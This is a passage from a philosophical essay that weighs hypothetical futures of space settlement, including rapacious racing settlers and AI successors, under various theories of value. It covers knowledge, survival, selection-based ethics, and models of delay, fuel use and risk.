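Reports from explorers help a home civilisation only if they arrive. Olson's limit on which new colonies can send a signal home also restricts longer exchanges. With *v* again as the speed of expansion, the share of the settled volume that can exchange at least *n* signals with home, each sent after the last has arrived, is

1/(1 + *nv*)³.

If colonisation spreads at close to the speed of light, only about one colony in 27 can report home and get a reply, and fewer than one in a thousand can exchange ten signals. A colony in the nearest large galaxy outside our own group, about 6 million light years away, could exchange about 2,770 signals with us before the expansion of space cut it off. A colony in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange around 70. Colonies within our own group face no such limit, because gravity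 holds the galaxies together.

If knowledge has value only when it reaches home, most of the settled universe contributes no valuable knowledge. If the edge of the rapacious future moves at almost the speed of light, about 12.5 of its 100 regions could ever report home, compared with about 12.4 of the flourishing future's 98. By this standard, the rapacious settlers burn 95% of their resources to gain about an eighth of a region that can report home. Slowing down would raise the share of colonies that can report home but lower their number, because fewer would be close enough to reach in time.

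The result is less bleak if people only need to share knowledge with someone, because each group of galaxies can remain a community. Many of these communities would rediscover the same things, which wouldn't matter if each knower counts separately. But if each discovery counts only once, separate groups would add mainly what they learnt about their own surroundings or created for themselves.

If knowledge had value only when shared across the whole civilisation, the restrained future would be the best of the four, unless the faster civilisations learnt enough before losing contact to make up for it. But that condition is hard to believe, because a historian's knowledge doesn't seem to lose its value when someone in another galaxy, whom she could never have met, can't read her book.

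### Whether advancement is only a means

One objection is that technological advancement is good only for what it brings. Medicine, for example, matters because it cures people. This seems right about the level of technology. Suppose two civilisations have members who live exactly the same lives, but one also has a store of advanced machines that nobody will ever use or know about. It is hard to see why that civilisation's future would be better. In the test futures, technology already affects how many people there are and how well they live, so adding a bonus for it would count the same benefits twice.

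The objection is less convincing for achievement. In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argues that the value of an achievement's product can't fully explain the value of the achievement. The product of a marathon, for example, is only that someone has crossed a line. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point about a woman who writes a dissertation. She is proud of having done the work as well as of what she learnt, and she would not feel the same if a pill had given her the knowledge.

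A hedonist can reply that climbers enjoy the climb and authors enjoy feeling proud. Frankena's list includes "experiences of achievement", which someone could have without achieving anything. Suppose a scientist dies believing she has cured a terrible disease, but a flatterer faked her results. If her life was as good as it would have been had the cure worked, achievement matters only for how it feels. Anyone who thinks she missed out on something must value real achievement for its own sake. The example also tests whether knowledge has value of its own, since she believed something false about her life's work.

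People who find this convincing can still disagree about how much knowledge and achievement matter compared with happiness. Hurka says achievement is one good among others and can sometimes be outweighed, and Bradford agrees that there are often more important things to do. The latest machines also don't always lead to more final value, since settlers who gave up some of their technology might understand their surroundings just as well and have to work harder for what they achieved.

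## Expansion and survival valued for their own sake

Better technology lets settlers reach more of the universe, and someone could think that reaching more of it is good in itself. Under the pure expansion criterion, a future is better the more space its settlers occupy, whoever they are and whatever they do. The rapacious future ranks first with 100 regions, the flourishing and uniform futures tie at 98, and the restrained future ranks last with one.

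The agents' welfare makes no difference to this ranking. The rapacious future would still rank first if its agents suffered, felt nothing, or killed everyone on Earth before they left. A civilisation that placed one of Armstrong and Sandberg's "police probes" in each of 99 regions, and nothing else, would rank above the flourishing future because it would occupy one more region.

Hanson expects racers to leave many places deserted, so anyone who holds this view also has to decide whether a region still counts after its settlers have gone. If it counts only while occupied, survival matters as well as reach. Suppose that keeping a region occupied uses 0.01 units of resources every billion years, and that settlers use all the resources they have left after travel for this.

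| Future | Regions reached | Billions of years each region lasts | Regions × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing or uniform | 98 | 90 | 8,820 |
| Rapacious | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Restrained | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The rapacious future reaches furthest, and the restrained future lasts longest. The flourishing and uniform futures do best when reach and duration are combined. Someone who values survival for its own sake therefore has a reason to oppose burning 95% of everything for speed, even if she doesn't care about welfare.

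Few people seem to value expansion for its own sake. Anyone who did would see an improvement if a probe landed on a dead rock in one more galaxy, copied itself once and did nothing for a billion years. Most writers who praise expansion want something in particular to spread, such as life, ecosystems, humanity or intelligence.

### Life and ecosystems

The chemist Michael Mautner's "panbiotic ethics" probably comes closest to valuing expansion for its own sake. Lo Sapio (2026), in *Positive Cosmic Redundancy Principle*, explains that Mautner holds that life has intrinsic value in any form. Mautner therefore thinks that spreading life through the universe is good, even as microbes, and even if nothing recognisably human remains.

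Whether rapacious agents satisfy this depends on how life is defined. They qualify if life is anything that uses energy to copy itself, but not if it requires cells and genes, unless they carry these with them. A definition that requires evolution would, oddly, exclude probes that copy themselves perfectly but include badly made ones that make copying errors.

It is hard to find a principled reason to value microbes for their own sake but not machines. People who value all living things often say that even a bacterium has a good of its own, since it can thrive or be damaged. But a probe can also work well or badly. Requiring consciousness would probably exclude the bacterium too.

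Even if the agents are alive, their only advantage is that they occupy the most regions. They support far less life than the flourishing future does, so anyone who cares how much life there is will prefer the flourishing future. Mautner's aim also doesn't require settlers, since people in the restrained future could stay at home and send capsules of microbes everywhere else.

In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) makes an environmental case for expansion, but simple seeding would not satisfy her. Her view is ecocentric, meaning that it places the highest value on a whole living system, including the rocks, water and air that life depends on. For her, the most valuable thing is Earth's ecosphere, together with its long past and whatever it may become. The well-being of individual organisms also has intrinsic value, but at a lower level.

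Owe gives three reasons for spreading life beyond Earth. First, life confined to one planet will eventually die, if only because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable. Second, value matters equally wherever and whenever it occurs, and there is far more room for it beyond Earth. Third, she wants life to flourish as well as survive. Microbes might survive on another planet with little help, but diverse life needs large and resilient environments. People could build these from scratch, or alter some planets while leaving billions of others as they are.

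Owe's conditions exclude the rapacious agents. She asks how a future with only one form of being, whether human, posthuman or AI, could be better than one with trillions of forms. A rapacious future with 50 kinds of machine is a harder case, because she allows that technological design might replace natural evolution and that future ecosystems might be fundamentally different from today's. Raiders, guards and growers that depend on one another are a sort of ecosystem, and their history began on Earth. The requirement that life flourish still rules them out, because they leave very little for anything to flourish on.

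The flourishing future might not satisfy Owe either, because its 100 kinds of life could all be digital minds with no living world around them. She would also want its builders to limit suffering in their new Earths, a problem she lists among the unsolved challenges.

Owe compares refusing to expand to shutting a door on all future life because a few generations of one species behaved badly. But expansion can also prevent future life, because no forest or reef can grow in a region once rapacious agents have burnt its resources. A civilisation that waits at home at least leaves those resources in place for a while.

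### A second home

Lo Sapio sees off-world settlement mainly as a safeguard. He places himself between "cosmic expansionism", which treats settling space as a moral imperative, and "earthism", which holds that the effort distracts people from protecting the planet they have. He bets that the human species has cosmic importance and concludes that having somewhere else to live is worthwhile. His positive cosmic redundancy principle permits investment in space provided that it strengthens our obligations to Earth and is not motivated by a wish to escape or replace the planet.

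Redundancy is valuable because of what it protects, and its benefits diminish quickly. If each settlement has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a given period, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing every settlement is 1% with two and one in 10 billion with ten. Going from 98 regions to 100 adds practically no protection. Owe adds that the risks must be independent, because a Mars base that depends on supplies from Earth will fail when Earth does.

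A backup also has to preserve the original, so machines that abandoned every human aim would not safeguard humanity. If they used up Earth as fuel, they would directly violate Lo Sapio's condition. It is much less clear how his principle applies to machines that leave Earth safe and ruin everything else, because it covers when people may invest in space and doesn't rank distant futures in which no one's obligations to Earth are at stake.

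Some opponents of expansion also look to people's motives. Lo Sapio reports the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that wanting to remake Mars shows hubris and an insensitivity to beauty. Sparrow is judging the character of the people who would change the planet, so his argument doesn't require Mars to have value of its own. By that standard, anyone who deliberately launched rapacious probes would show bad character, whatever the probes later achieved.

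### Intelligence and energy

Effective accelerationism is a movement that began online among technologists in 2022. Its supporters want intelligence and energy use to grow as fast as possible, and many don't mind whether the intelligence is biological. Part of their case comes from a contested idea in physics that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and disperse more energy. They see life, markets and AI as successive results of this tendency and want to advance it.

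The rapacious future does very well if energy use is the only measure of value. Every civilisation in the model eventually uses all the resources it holds, so the totals are 100 for the rapacious future and 98 for the flourishing and uniform ones. The rapacious agents also use most of their resources sooner. But stars disperse enormous amounts of energy on their own, and it is hard to see why dispersing it faster would be an accomplishment.

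An accelerationist who values intelligence has a good reason to reject rapacious settlers, because after travel they have about a seventeenth of the resources that the other fast civilisations can use for thinking. An accelerationist who values energy use has almost no reason to reject them. The two goals can even conflict. If Sandberg and colleagues are right that waiting for the universe to cool allows more computation, the civilisation that thinks the most might use hardly any energy for a very long time.

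### A worthy successor

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella also wants something greater than humanity to take over, but he sets a standard for it. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life.

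Rapacious agents have the power that Faggella's definition requires, but they seem to lack the wisdom, and few people would gladly hand them the future. That last condition, however, depends on who is asked. A person who valued expansion above everything would welcome the agents that Shulman called Locusts, which want only to expand. Because the definition leaves each judge to supply a theory of value, it can't resolve a disagreement between judges whose theories differ.

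The cosmologist Martin Rees offers a more definite condition in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an interview for Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory. For Rees, a great deal depends on whether the successors have experiences. This condition would exclude rapacious machines that feel nothing, but it would still allow ones that feel mostly pain, so consciousness can't be enough by itself.

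Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* thinks many versions of it are obviously bad but sees no legitimate way yet to rule out all of them. The commenter argues that anyone who says what determines value has to accept that replacing humans might produce the most value.

Some people avoid this by caring whether the settlers descend from us. *Why I am not a successionist* expresses a preference for our actual descendants settling the planets, even if they spread more slowly and produced less total value. That condition rules out kind and happy machines as well as rapacious ones.

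Great intelligence may not ensure that a successor survives. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* describes hypothetical "Ants 2.0", which have the bodies of ants and the intelligence of pigeons but no instinct to dig nests, leave trails to food, sting predators or tend their young. They soon die out, but only after replacing all the ordinary ants.

### Hanson on successors that last

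Hanson's account centres on survival. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, his interview with Faggella for The Trajectory, he warns that humanity is losing the capacities that made earlier civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order.

*Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, an October 2026 post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the reasoning behind this. Cultures improve by evolution only if there are many of them, if the badly adapted ones fail, and if conditions don't change too fast. A few centuries ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease destroyed many of them. The rest have since merged into a few rich and peaceful cultures that almost never die. Hanson thinks basic values now change quickly with little to weed out the harmful changes, and his clearest example is falling fertility.

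Hanson expects the Amish and the Haredim, two religious groups that double in number about every 20 years, to gain ground as a result. At that rate, a group grows 32-fold in a century. He argues that anyone who wants democracy, gender equality or open inquiry to last must make them part of a culture that can survive.

Hanson allows that other things matter besides survival. In the Overcoming Bias post *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias*, he compares us to people who have an hour to pack one suitcase before an invasion. What they pack matters, but packing and leaving matters more. He also predicts that humanity won't reach the stars until its values favour adaptation more strongly, and that distant descendants will probably value adaptation directly. A commenter complained that the post offered very little evidence.

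Rapacious agents meet the requirement of adaptiveness, at least while the race lasts, and Hanson adds no condition that excludes them. But he is describing what any set of values needs in order to last, and many other agents could meet that requirement. Shulman's Eudaimonians, who race first and create happy lives later, would also be adaptive.

Hanson is also less worried than most about values changing along the way. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. By his summary, they argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that joyful or valuable states of mind are so rare that the AI is unlikely to have any. Hanson objects that the same argument would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including biological ones. If it were sound, we would also have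 to prevent every large change in our own descendants.

Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it may change faster. He replied that cultures also change quickly, and that the number of years matters less than how much happens to the creatures living through them. He also doubts that joy is rare, that an AI's training tells us nothing about its later aims, and that we can influence AI only at the start.

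Readers discussing a copy of the post disagreed about how predictable such changes are. Falk Lieder thought a taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things and a new food can set them off. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have foreseen poetry, chess or monasticism in the same way.

Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, proposes a "Shakespeare test" in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. The test asks whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare's plays. If families, lovers and enemies had changed so much that the plays no longer applied to them, he would regard the result as a horror, even though life continued.

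The Shakespeare test excludes rapacious agents with no relationships. It might also exclude gentle, happy beings who reproduce alone and never quarrel, though their lives don't seem worthless. Hanson is right that change alone doesn't remove value. But his argument gives only a general reason for hope about changed descendants, and the rapacious future is a specific case in which they burn nearly everything.

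### From survival to value

A bolder argument would make the rapacious future good by definition:

1. Over a long enough time, selection determines which agents and values survive.
2. In the rapacious future, rapacious agents and their values survive.
3. Selection therefore favoured them.
4. Therefore, what they value is good, and so is the future they create.

The last step requires the further premise that whatever selection favours is good. The first three statements describe what happens, and no description of what happens implies that it ought to happen.

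The missing premise is hard to believe once stated. Selection favours whatever suits the conditions, so if there were more dust between the stars, tougher and slower seeds would win Hanson's race. It would be strange if the amount of dust affected what is good. The premise also can't rank the test futures, because whatever survived in each one would make that future good.

Any claim about who survives must specify a date. Rapacious agents may hold the most territory after 4 billion years but none after 6 billion, when people in the restrained future are still alive.

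Among human groups, for example, the Shakers, a celibate Christian community, have almost died out, while the Amish keep growing. Their birth rates explain the difference but don't show which group lived better.

Hanson comes closest to the missing premise in *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*, another October 2026 post on Overcoming Bias. He rejects "folk morality", the belief that there are stable moral rules for everyone and that humanity is gradually discovering them. In his view, people accept the morals their culture teaches, and selection then favours the more adaptive ones. He writes that "the universe only speaks on morals via evolution", and he wants experts who advise on policy to think in these terms.

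This could mean either that only adaptive morals will last or that adaptive morals are correct. The first could be true even if the second is false. A commenter on the post pointed out that it matters whether moral realism is true, that is, whether some moral claims are correct regardless of what anyone believes.

Elsewhere, Hanson relies on a standard other than selection. In Overcoming Bias' *More Fatal Conceits*, he discusses the economist Friedrich Hayek's fear that abandoning capitalism would bring down civilisation, and remarks that this would be bad more because of the suffering than because cultural evolution had gone wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, he treats welfare and adaptation as different goals when he criticises a proposal for a world government that would maximise welfare, because its author doesn't explain how that fits with maximising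 adaptation.

A better reply for defenders of the argument is that our own concern for happiness, variety and knowledge also came from selection, so we have no neutral position from which to condemn the values that replace ours. If we explain away a rapacious agent's love of speed as a product of selection, it could explain away our love of children in the same way.

The reply is right about where our values came from, but it doesn't support the missing premise. If a value loses its authority because selection produced it, then the value of survival loses its authority too, since selection explains it most easily of all. Nobody would then have grounds for ranking the futures, so the reply wouldn't favour the one with the rapacious agents.

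People can also criticise some of their values without standing outside all of them. *Evolution and Morality*, a 2014 blog post, accepts that evolution may explain why we favour close relatives but calls it a terrible guide to what is right. Someone can notice that a stranger's pain hurts as much as a cousin's and decide that it matters as much. The ability to reason this way also evolved, as did the ability to do arithmetic, but we don't judge whether a sum is correct by whether it helps people have more children.

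This kind of criticism might continue after humans. An essay in Forethought's newsletter proposes handing decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them. It presents this as better than fixing today's values in place or accepting whatever mixture of humans and AIs emerges. The proposal assumes that some changes of mind are improvements, which anyone whose only standard is survival would have to deny.

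Moral realism doesn't make the argument work. If realism is true, selection may have given us mistaken values, but it may have given the rapacious agents values that are just as mistaken. If realism is false, no values, including those that spread, are objectively better than others, and people can still judge the four futures by what they care about after careful thought.

The reply still gives a reason for modesty, since people who know how their values arose should hesitate before calling every unfamiliar way of life worthless. This gives some support to Hanson's tolerance of changed descendants, but no reason to favour the ones that spread fastest. Hanson is also right that values can't affect the future unless someone carries them forward. In the flourishing future, the settlers do so in 98 regions.

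## Choosing how fast and how freely to expand

Someone who knows which values the settlers should have still has to decide when to send them, how much of their resources they should use to expand faster, and how closely to control them.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives. He assumed 10<sup>13</sup> stars, each powering computers that run 10<sup>25</sup> human-like minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, that comes to 10<sup>36</sup> lives a year.

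Ord's estimate sounds much less alarming. He puts the loss from each year of delay at about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or three or four of its 20 billion galaxies. Waiting a year shortens the farthest distance a traveller can reach by about one light year out of 16.5 billion. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the share of volume lost is about three times the share of distance lost.

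The two figures seem so different because Bostrom counts lives and Ord gives a fraction, but both losses are tiny shares of an enormous total. If the stars could power Bostrom's minds for 10 billion years, the supercluster would support 10<sup>46</sup> lives in all, and a year's delay would lose one ten-billionth of them.

The two losses are separate, since one comes from starlight that nobody uses and the other from galaxies that move out of range. On the total view, a thousand-year delay reduces the future's value by about three parts in 10 million, counting both losses. The delay is worth accepting if it raises the chance of a good future by a larger proportion than that. Bostrom drew a similar conclusion from his own figures, arguing that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

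On the average view, a delay is hardly a loss, because having fewer settlers at the same welfare leaves the average almost unchanged. On a strict person-affecting view, none of the 10<sup>29</sup> lives count, but there can still be reason to hurry, because people alive today will die before a slow programme benefits them.

### Speed against safety

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a constant speed and gets the same value each year from every star it has settled. The number of settled stars, like the volume settled, grows with the cube of both speed and time.

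The model includes a yearly risk, *r*, of an event that cancels the long-term effect of today's choices. Such an event might be a catastrophe that ends civilisation, or the arrival of another species that would have filled the space anyway. The chance that nothing of the kind has happened by time *t* is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Multiplying this by the value produced each year, which grows as (*vt*)³, and adding up all future years gives a total proportional to

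*v*³ / *r*⁴.

Doubling the speed therefore multiplies expected value by eight, while halving the risk *r* multiplies it by 16. If going faster makes disaster more likely, doubling the speed is worthwhile only if it raises *r* by less than 68%. Tarsney assumes settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so they could go at most ten times faster, but *r* could be thousands of times lower than a pessimist fears.

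Tarsney accounts for the emptiness between galaxies, which the simple formula leaves out. His worked example compares spending a million dollars on human survival with spending it on public health. Spending it on survival is worth about 3.3 times as much if *r* is one in 10,000 a year, and about 33,000 times as much if *r* is one in 100,000. Lowering *r* from one in a million to one in 10 million raises this ratio only about 30-fold, because at those values the settlers have already filled the Milky Way, and stars are much sparser outside it.

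Starting settlement later makes little difference in this model. Spending the money on survival is better if *r* is below 0.000135, and Tarsney finds that a 500-year delay lowers that threshold only to 0.000133. At a risk of one in 100,000 a year, such a delay loses about 0.5% of the value from settlement, and permanently reducing *r* by little more than a tenth of one per cent would make up for it.

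These figures assume that waiting at home is no more dangerous than living in other star systems. If the risk of disaster at home were one in 1,000 each year, waiting 500 years would mean a 39% chance of disaster before anyone left.

### How much to burn

A simple illustration shows how much fuel a civilisation should use if it wants resources for something else. Let *b* be the share of its resources it burns on travel, and suppose its speed varies as *b*<sup>*ε*</sup>, where *ε* is a small number. The volume it settles then varies as *b*<sup>3*ε*</sup>, and the resources it has left vary as

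(1 − *b*) × *b*<sup>3*ε*</sup>.

This is greatest when *b* = 3*ε*/(1 + 3*ε*). Burning a little more gains enough territory to outweigh the resources used up only while *b* is below that share.

If *ε* is 0.01, it is best to burn about 3% of the resources, which gives 90% of the greatest possible volume. The civilisation then keeps about 87% of what it would have if it could settle everything and burn nothing. Burning 95% gives 99.8% of the greatest volume but leaves only 5% of the resources.

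Close to the speed of light, *ε* is probably lower still. Based on the energy needed and the volume gained, *ε* is about 0.007 for going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed. From 99.9% to 99.99%, *ε* is below 0.001, and the best share to burn falls to about 0.2%.

Most criteria that reward having more happy people give the same answer. The square-root measure of variety does too if the number of kinds of life is fixed. If every new region develops its own kinds, extra territory is worth more on that measure, and the best share rises to almost 6%.

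An agent that values only volume burns everything, because *b*<sup>3*ε*</sup> keeps rising until nothing is left. Someone who expects the settlers to suffer also rejects the 3% answer, and would rather burn either nothing, which keeps the settlers at home, or everything, which leaves nothing to support them.

### Betting the whole future

Civilisations also have to choose between a safe, modest future and a gamble on a much better one. Value is linear if twice as much of something good is always twice as good. It is bounded if no amount can raise it above some ceiling, so further additions eventually matter very little. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse use this distinction in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) when they ask how hard it is to reach a near-best future.

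Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who works at Forethought, discusses the same research in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026). The essay claims that using only half of space's resources well loses as much expected value as a 50% chance of extinction. This comparison assumes that value is linear in resources and that survival would otherwise guarantee a near-best future.

Another case in the essay has a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance that survivors reach a near-best future, and other futures only 1% as good. According to the essay, the extinction risk is as bad as lowering the odds of a near-best future by 1.9%. The stated assumptions give about 1.2 percentage points, which slightly strengthens the argument. On a linear view, a small improvement in what settlers do could be worth as much as removing a large risk that there will be no settlers.

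Bounded value makes gambling less attractive. If the value of a future is *T*/(*T* + 10), where *T* is total welfare, a guaranteed half of the flourishing future has a *T* of 44.1 and a value of 0.82. An even chance of the whole flourishing future or nothing has an expected value of 0.45. If value is instead equal to *T*, both options have an expected value of 44.1.

How cautious someone with bounded values is depends on where value begins to level off. If the 10 in the formula were 1,000, the guaranteed half would score 0.042 and the gamble 0.041. Someone with bounded values can therefore be as willing to gamble as someone with linear values, if everything at stake is small compared with the ceiling.

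### When staying home is the better bet

Suppose a civilisation can guarantee the restrained future or allow open expansion, which leads to either the flourishing future or the rapacious one. Let *F*, *X* and *H* be the values of the flourishing, rapacious and restrained futures. Restraint has the higher expected value when the probability of the rapacious future is above

(*F* − *H*) / (*F* − *X*).

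| Criterion | Welfare in the rapacious future | Restraint is better above |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | −0.5 | 96% |
| Total view, suffering counts a hundredfold | −0.5 | 26% |
| Critical level of 0.6 | −0.5 | 86% |
| Bounded value, *T*/(*T* + 10) | 0 | 90% |
| Square-root measure, one kind of agent | −0.5 | 95% |
| Average view | Anything below 1 | 0% |
| Pure expansion | Any | Never |

On the total view, expansion is worth a very high risk of the rapacious future, because that future contains so few people and giving up the flourishing future would lose a great deal of value. If the agents were mildly happy, at +0.5, restraint would never be the best choice on the total view, since even the rapacious future would be better than the restrained one. The average view ranks the flourishing and restrained futures equally, so any risk is a reason not to expand.

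The 26% threshold assumes that nobody suffers in the flourishing future. If 1% of people in that future lived at −1, the same weighting would favour restraint even without any risk of rapacious settlers.

With more realistic proportions, the total view favours open expansion even at lower odds of a flourishing future. If a restrained civilisation kept only our own group of galaxies, and the rapacious future had no value either way, a one-in-320-million chance of the flourishing future would justify open expansion. Tarsney warns that arguments resting on tiny chances of enormous value can be accused of fanaticism. But if the rapacious agents would have a welfare of −0.5, the threshold for an acceptable risk of the rapacious future can't rise above about 97%, however little there is at home.

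The thresholds also assume that restraint works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone launches rapacious probes despite a ban. If suffering counts a hundredfold, restraint then has an expected value of −49.2 instead of 1, and the threshold for choosing it rises from 26% to 41%.

### Stopping the race

Settling widely while preventing the race would be better than either restraint or open expansion. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the spread of farming as an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Hanson's race at the frontier would be another example.

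Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop this:

- **World government:** one authority bans practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- **Strong coordination:** separate powers agree to avoid those practices and keep to the agreement.
- **Strong defensive advantage:** communities can defend themselves so easily that they can ignore what their rivals do.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without world government, coordination or strong enough defence, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail. If world government has a 30% chance, coordination has a 40% chance without world government, and defence has a 50% chance of being strong enough without either, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. These numbers are invented, and an evolutionary future need not be rapacious or even bad. But anyone who dismisses the danger has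 to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold.

Recent history may make people too confident that inefficient customs can survive. Assadi argues that societies can keep such customs today because wealth is well above subsistence, and because technology changes too fast for selection to settle on the most competitive customs. Both conditions could end if growth reaches physical limits.

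He also thinks advanced AI could make deliberate choice easier, because it could preserve a detailed record of a civilisation's values, enforce its laws without ageing, and return to an earlier state if its goals drifted.

Defensive advantage protects galaxies that settlers already hold, but it is less useful at the frontier, where settlers can still race for unclaimed ones. It would help most if a government or an agreement had already divided up the unclaimed galaxies. Even then, the problem would return whenever two civilisations from different planets met.

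A power strong enough to stop anyone from launching a probe could also stop people from doing almost anything else. It might become a tyranny, or it might merely be incompetent, or so afraid of new competitors that it ended exploration and experiment. People who want strong control tend to imagine that whoever holds it will share their aims, but the power they get may be much worse.

Suppose open expansion has an even chance of leading to the flourishing future or the rapacious one, with *w* at −0.5. A strong authority would cut the chance of the rapacious future to 10%, but it might turn into a tyranny that settles 98 regions and keeps everyone there at −0.5. On the total view, the tyranny has a value of −44.1, against −2.5 for the rapacious future, because it doesn't burn the resources that keep its victims alive. The authority raises expected value only if the chance of tyranny is below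 about 27%. If suffering counts a hundredfold, that chance has to be below about 3%, so people who most fear suffering also have reason to fear a strong authority.

Assadi accepts that preventing an evolutionary future might prove impossible, or might increase other risks.

### Renouncing expansion

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks expansion itself would push humanity towards an authoritarian world state. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that people should give up many of their ambitions in space because pursuing them makes extinction more likely. According to Milligan's *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (2024), Deudney has three other main worries: weapons in space could make nuclear war more likely, people could use asteroid-deflection technology to aim asteroids at Earth, and a colony on Mars might eventually fight a devastating war with Earth.

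In *Dark Skies*, Deudney accepts weather and communications satellites and wants space activity to concentrate on nuclear security and protecting the environment, according to a critical review by Roy (2020). Deudney also expects small settlements to be oppressive. One disturbed person could destroy the air supply, so the authorities would have to watch everyone closely.

Roy replies that aircraft and cruise missiles can deliver nuclear weapons without going through space, and that people will develop dangerous technologies on Earth whether or not anyone settles Mars. He also suggests that independent colonies could restrain a tyrannical world government. But he concedes that people who want to settle space must explain how they would stop one malicious person from steering an asteroid or a starship into Earth.

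Milligan expects space expansion to be beneficial overall, with significant harms in particular places, and rejects the assumption that it must lead to either utopia or disaster. He sees no obviously safer path for a planet already in crisis. Studying other planets could also help people understand Earth's climate, as research on Venus and Mars helped them understand the greenhouse effect.

Deudney's argument supports a long pause better than a permanent ban, because most of it concerns weapons and politics within the Solar System, and the dangers he describes come mainly from the early stages of settlement. A supporter of the total view could accept all four of his worries and wait a thousand years for safer institutions, but renouncing distant galaxies for ever would give up almost everything of value on that view.

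### Growing inward

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that advanced civilisations would have little reason to expand. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading, with a "city-state", which stays compact and tries to use what it has as efficiently as possible. He thinks that once minds no longer reproduce biologically, they will lose the drives that made humans have large families and fill new territory.

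They could also live at home for a very long time. Nuclear fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into usable energy. Ćirković says the gravitational field of a dead star or black hole holds at least ten times as much. Tiny probes could study the rest of the universe without anyone settling it. A compact civilisation would avoid destroying alien life, and it would have no large colonial forces that a tyrant could turn on its own citizens. He thinks Hanson's burning frontier is such a clear warning that civilisations would see it early and choose another path.

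This gives a civilisation good reasons to be efficient, but efficiency doesn't make other galaxies worthless. If better technology gets ten times as much value out of one region, it can do the same in 98 regions. Like Hanson's seeds, non-biological minds can also face selection when they copy themselves and some copies spread faster. Ćirković, Sandberg and Armstrong later argued in their paper that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. By 2018, Ćirković was defending space settlement as humanity's only long-term option.

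Ivliev (2026), an independent researcher, offers a middle course in the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. He doubts that every civilisation would stay at home, because a small minority that wanted backups or knowledge could seed a large region on its own. He expects sensible civilisations to send small, quiet probes that carry archives, scientific instruments and perhaps the information needed to restore living things.

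Such probes would need little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could supply in a few hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would reach about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. Ivliev suggests that each probe should make only two or three copies, with regular audits and a way for the makers to shut it down.

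A limit on the number of copies each probe makes doesn't limit the total. If each of 10,000 probes made two copies and every copy did the same, the 17th generation would have more than a billion probes. The makers would also need to limit the number of generations, or trust that their order to stop would arrive in time.

A limit on replication is also only as reliable as the copying. If each copy had a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing its limit, the chance that at least one of a billion copies would lose it would be 0.1%. With a copy at each of the Milky Way's 200 billion stars, the chance would be 18%. Across billions of galaxies, at least one loss would be almost certain. Bounded replication is therefore safer for a civilisation that wants backups and knowledge than for one that wants to fill the reachable universe.

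### Dividing space

The criteria differ in what they would allow us to give up for safety. On the total view, long delays and strict checks on probes can be acceptable, but permanent restraint would lose about 99% of the flourishing future's value in the model. On the average view, giving up 97 regions would be no loss. The same might be true for someone who values knowledge shared across a civilisation. Someone who values variety could lose most of what she cares about if an authority imposed one way of life, even a very happy one. The pure expansion criterion would justify sacrificing everyone's welfare to gain territory and would rule out any limit that slowed the frontier.

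Space contains so many galaxies that people with different values might divide it instead of fighting over one plan. The next table shows the result of giving half the resources to settlers like those in the uniform future and half to settlers like those in the flourishing future.

| Criterion | All uniform | Half each | All flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 176.4 | 132.3 | 88.2 |
| Average view | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
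| Square-root measure | 18.8 | 79.7 | 93.9 |
| Regions settled | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The division achieves 75% of the better plan's value on the total view and 85% on the square-root measure. It works well because, on the square-root measure, halving every population in the flourishing future removes less than half the value. That measure would even favour giving about 4% of the resources to the very happy copies, since they add one more kind of life.

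People with bounded values can be generous too. With the formula *T*/(*T* + 10), a tenth of the flourishing future still has 52% of its value, so they could leave the other nine tenths to people with linear values, who would gain a great deal. Two groups with linear values and different aims cannot make this bargain, because every galaxy one gains is a full loss to the other. They might still prefer a guaranteed share to the losses and danger of a fight.

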